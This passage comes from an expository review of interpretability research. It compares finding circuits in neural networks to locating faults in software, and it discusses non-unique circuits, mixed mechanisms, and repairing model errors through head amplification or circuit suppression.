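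They next looked for ways to interpret each circuit as a set of logic gates that matched its neurons' activations, and found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but not to one.

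The count of 85 probably overstates the number of different mechanisms. A circuit qualified if it gave the right answers, whether or not it was minimal, so some of the 85 may be larger versions of others. The test also didn't include removing a circuit to see whether the full network would stop computing XOR. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that would also account for the components left out. They add that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network.

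Bayat Makou and colleagues found similar variety in real language models. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of unrelated words. The researchers ran ACDC three times for each of four word-frequency bands and a mixed control, in each of five models, which produced 75 circuits. Circuits for rare words were larger than those for common words in most models, and looked specialized.

However, two runs on the same frequency band differed almost as much as runs on different bands. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their combined edges, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. Adding the edges found for only one band to the edges common to all bands helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as that band, whereas specialized edges should mainly help their own band. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that each ACDC run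 finds one of many interchangeable circuits. They checked that their tests could detect real specialization by training small transformers to follow two different rules, which the tests did tell apart.

The circuits are not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from common words reached only 71.7% accuracy on rare words, while circuits from rare words reached 92.1% on common words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits.

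The opposite mistake is also possible, because one circuit can contain two mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
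| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, mixed equally | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit's edges indicate that it combines two mechanisms, since 15% of them appeared only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the circuit for boxes. Nothing in the bottom row indicates this.

A circuit can also fail to transfer between variants of what researchers consider one task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, for example with three people instead of two, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. They therefore propose first grouping prompts by their attribution scores, then finding a separate circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test.

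Both studies rely on running each circuit on the other circuit's prompts. This is more informative than comparing edges or measuring faithfulness, neither of which can establish how many mechanisms there are.

### Several fixes, one bug

A software bug can also have more than one correct location. In about 30% of real bug fixes, the developer adds missing code, so the faulty program has no defective statement to find. The fix for Closure-15, a bug in Defects4J, added a check after two similar ones, but the check would have worked equally well before or between them. For all such bugs, Pearson and colleagues listed by hand every position where the missing code could go, and gave a localizer credit for finding any of those positions.

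They could do this because they knew what the corrected program should do. The alternatives are also equivalent, since a programmer who has found one position doesn't need the others. Whether alternative circuits are equivalent depends on the purpose. Any faithful circuit may be enough to predict the model's answers, but someone who wants to remove a behavior has to find all the parts that can produce it.

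Also, about 76% of real fixes require several changes at once. The best mean EXAM score in Pearson and colleagues' study is 4.0% when finding any one of the defective statements is enough, and 19.1% when the programmer needs to find all of them. Most methods for finding a circuit have to solve the harder problem of finding all the parts.

### Repair as a test

In debugging, the final check is to change the suspected code and see whether the program then works. Interpretability researchers can try the same thing, but a change that fixes the problem may not be in the place that caused it. For example, in the program `sample`, stopping the sorting loop one step early fixes the output for the input `11 14`, although the loop is correct.

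Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that noise-based tracing, the method Zhang and Nanda later re-examined, gave almost no indication of which layer of a language model to edit to change a fact. Tracing had pointed to particular MLP layers, which one would expect to be the best place to edit, but edits often worked well in layers where tracing had not located the fact.

*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to repair errors without changing the parts that caused them. The study tested seven language models on closing the right number of parentheses in a line of code. Many attention heads and neurons favored a wrong number, but a few heads were reliable. One head in CodeLlama-7b was right almost every time, more often than the whole model. The repair method, RASTEER, ranks heads by how reliably their direct output favors the right token, then multiplies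 the output of the best ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Amplifying ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on the cases with three and four parentheses.

They also tried amplifying the heads that activation patching ranked highest. This worked about as well in models with more than a billion parameters but not in smaller ones. Patching finds heads that do intermediate work as well as those that write the answer, and amplifying the intermediate ones can be harmful even when the behavior depends on them. Amplifying five of them along with the ten best heads in GPT-2 Medium reduced accuracy from about 100% to 4%.

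A successful repair also did not identify a unique location. In Pythia-6.9b, two non-overlapping sets of four heads each raised accuracy to about 100%. Rai and colleagues caution that their synthetic prompts may exaggerate how well the method works. Gains on arithmetic were smaller, at most about 20 percentage points.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, look directly for the faulty parts. They define an error circuit as a small set of MLP units whose suppression corrects the model's wrong answers without making its correct answers wrong. They find the set by training a mask, first on corrected answers and then by reinforcement learning on the masked model's own attempts. Finally, they switch groups of units back on wherever this does no harm, much as delta debugging drops unnecessary changes.

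On mixed sets of failed school mathematics problems, suppressing about 1.5% of the units raised accuracy from 0% to 50.5% in Qwen3-8B and from 6% to 69% in Llama-3.1-8B. On narrower groups of similar problems, accuracy reached 76% to 95%. The choice of units matters, because random sets of units of the same size, given the same training, averaged no more than 13.5% on the groups where Liu and colleagues tried them.

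An error circuit is defined as one whose suppression fixes errors, so this success follows partly from the definition, and the accuracy figures include problems used to find the circuit. Reworded problems provide a more independent test. Suppressing the circuit raised accuracy on them in all ten groups, by an average of 46 percentage points in Llama but only 15 in Qwen. Suppressing one Qwen circuit raised accuracy from 0% to 91% on the original wording and from 0% to 23% on the new wording. Much of what the search found in Qwen therefore seems to depend on the wording.

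Liu and colleagues then retrained only the units in the circuit and measured accuracy on GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems. They compared this with LoRA, a common way to retrain a model through small added matrices, and with a circuit found without reinforcement learning:

| Model | Before | LoRA | Circuit without reinforcement learning | RESCUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80% | 88% | 87% | 91% |
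| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 50% | 73% | 77% |

The circuit gave the best result in both models, with little loss on other tasks. But the random sets were controls only for suppression, not retraining. Retraining an equal number of randomly chosen units would show how much of the improvement comes from having found the right place. Hase and colleagues raised the same question about editing facts.
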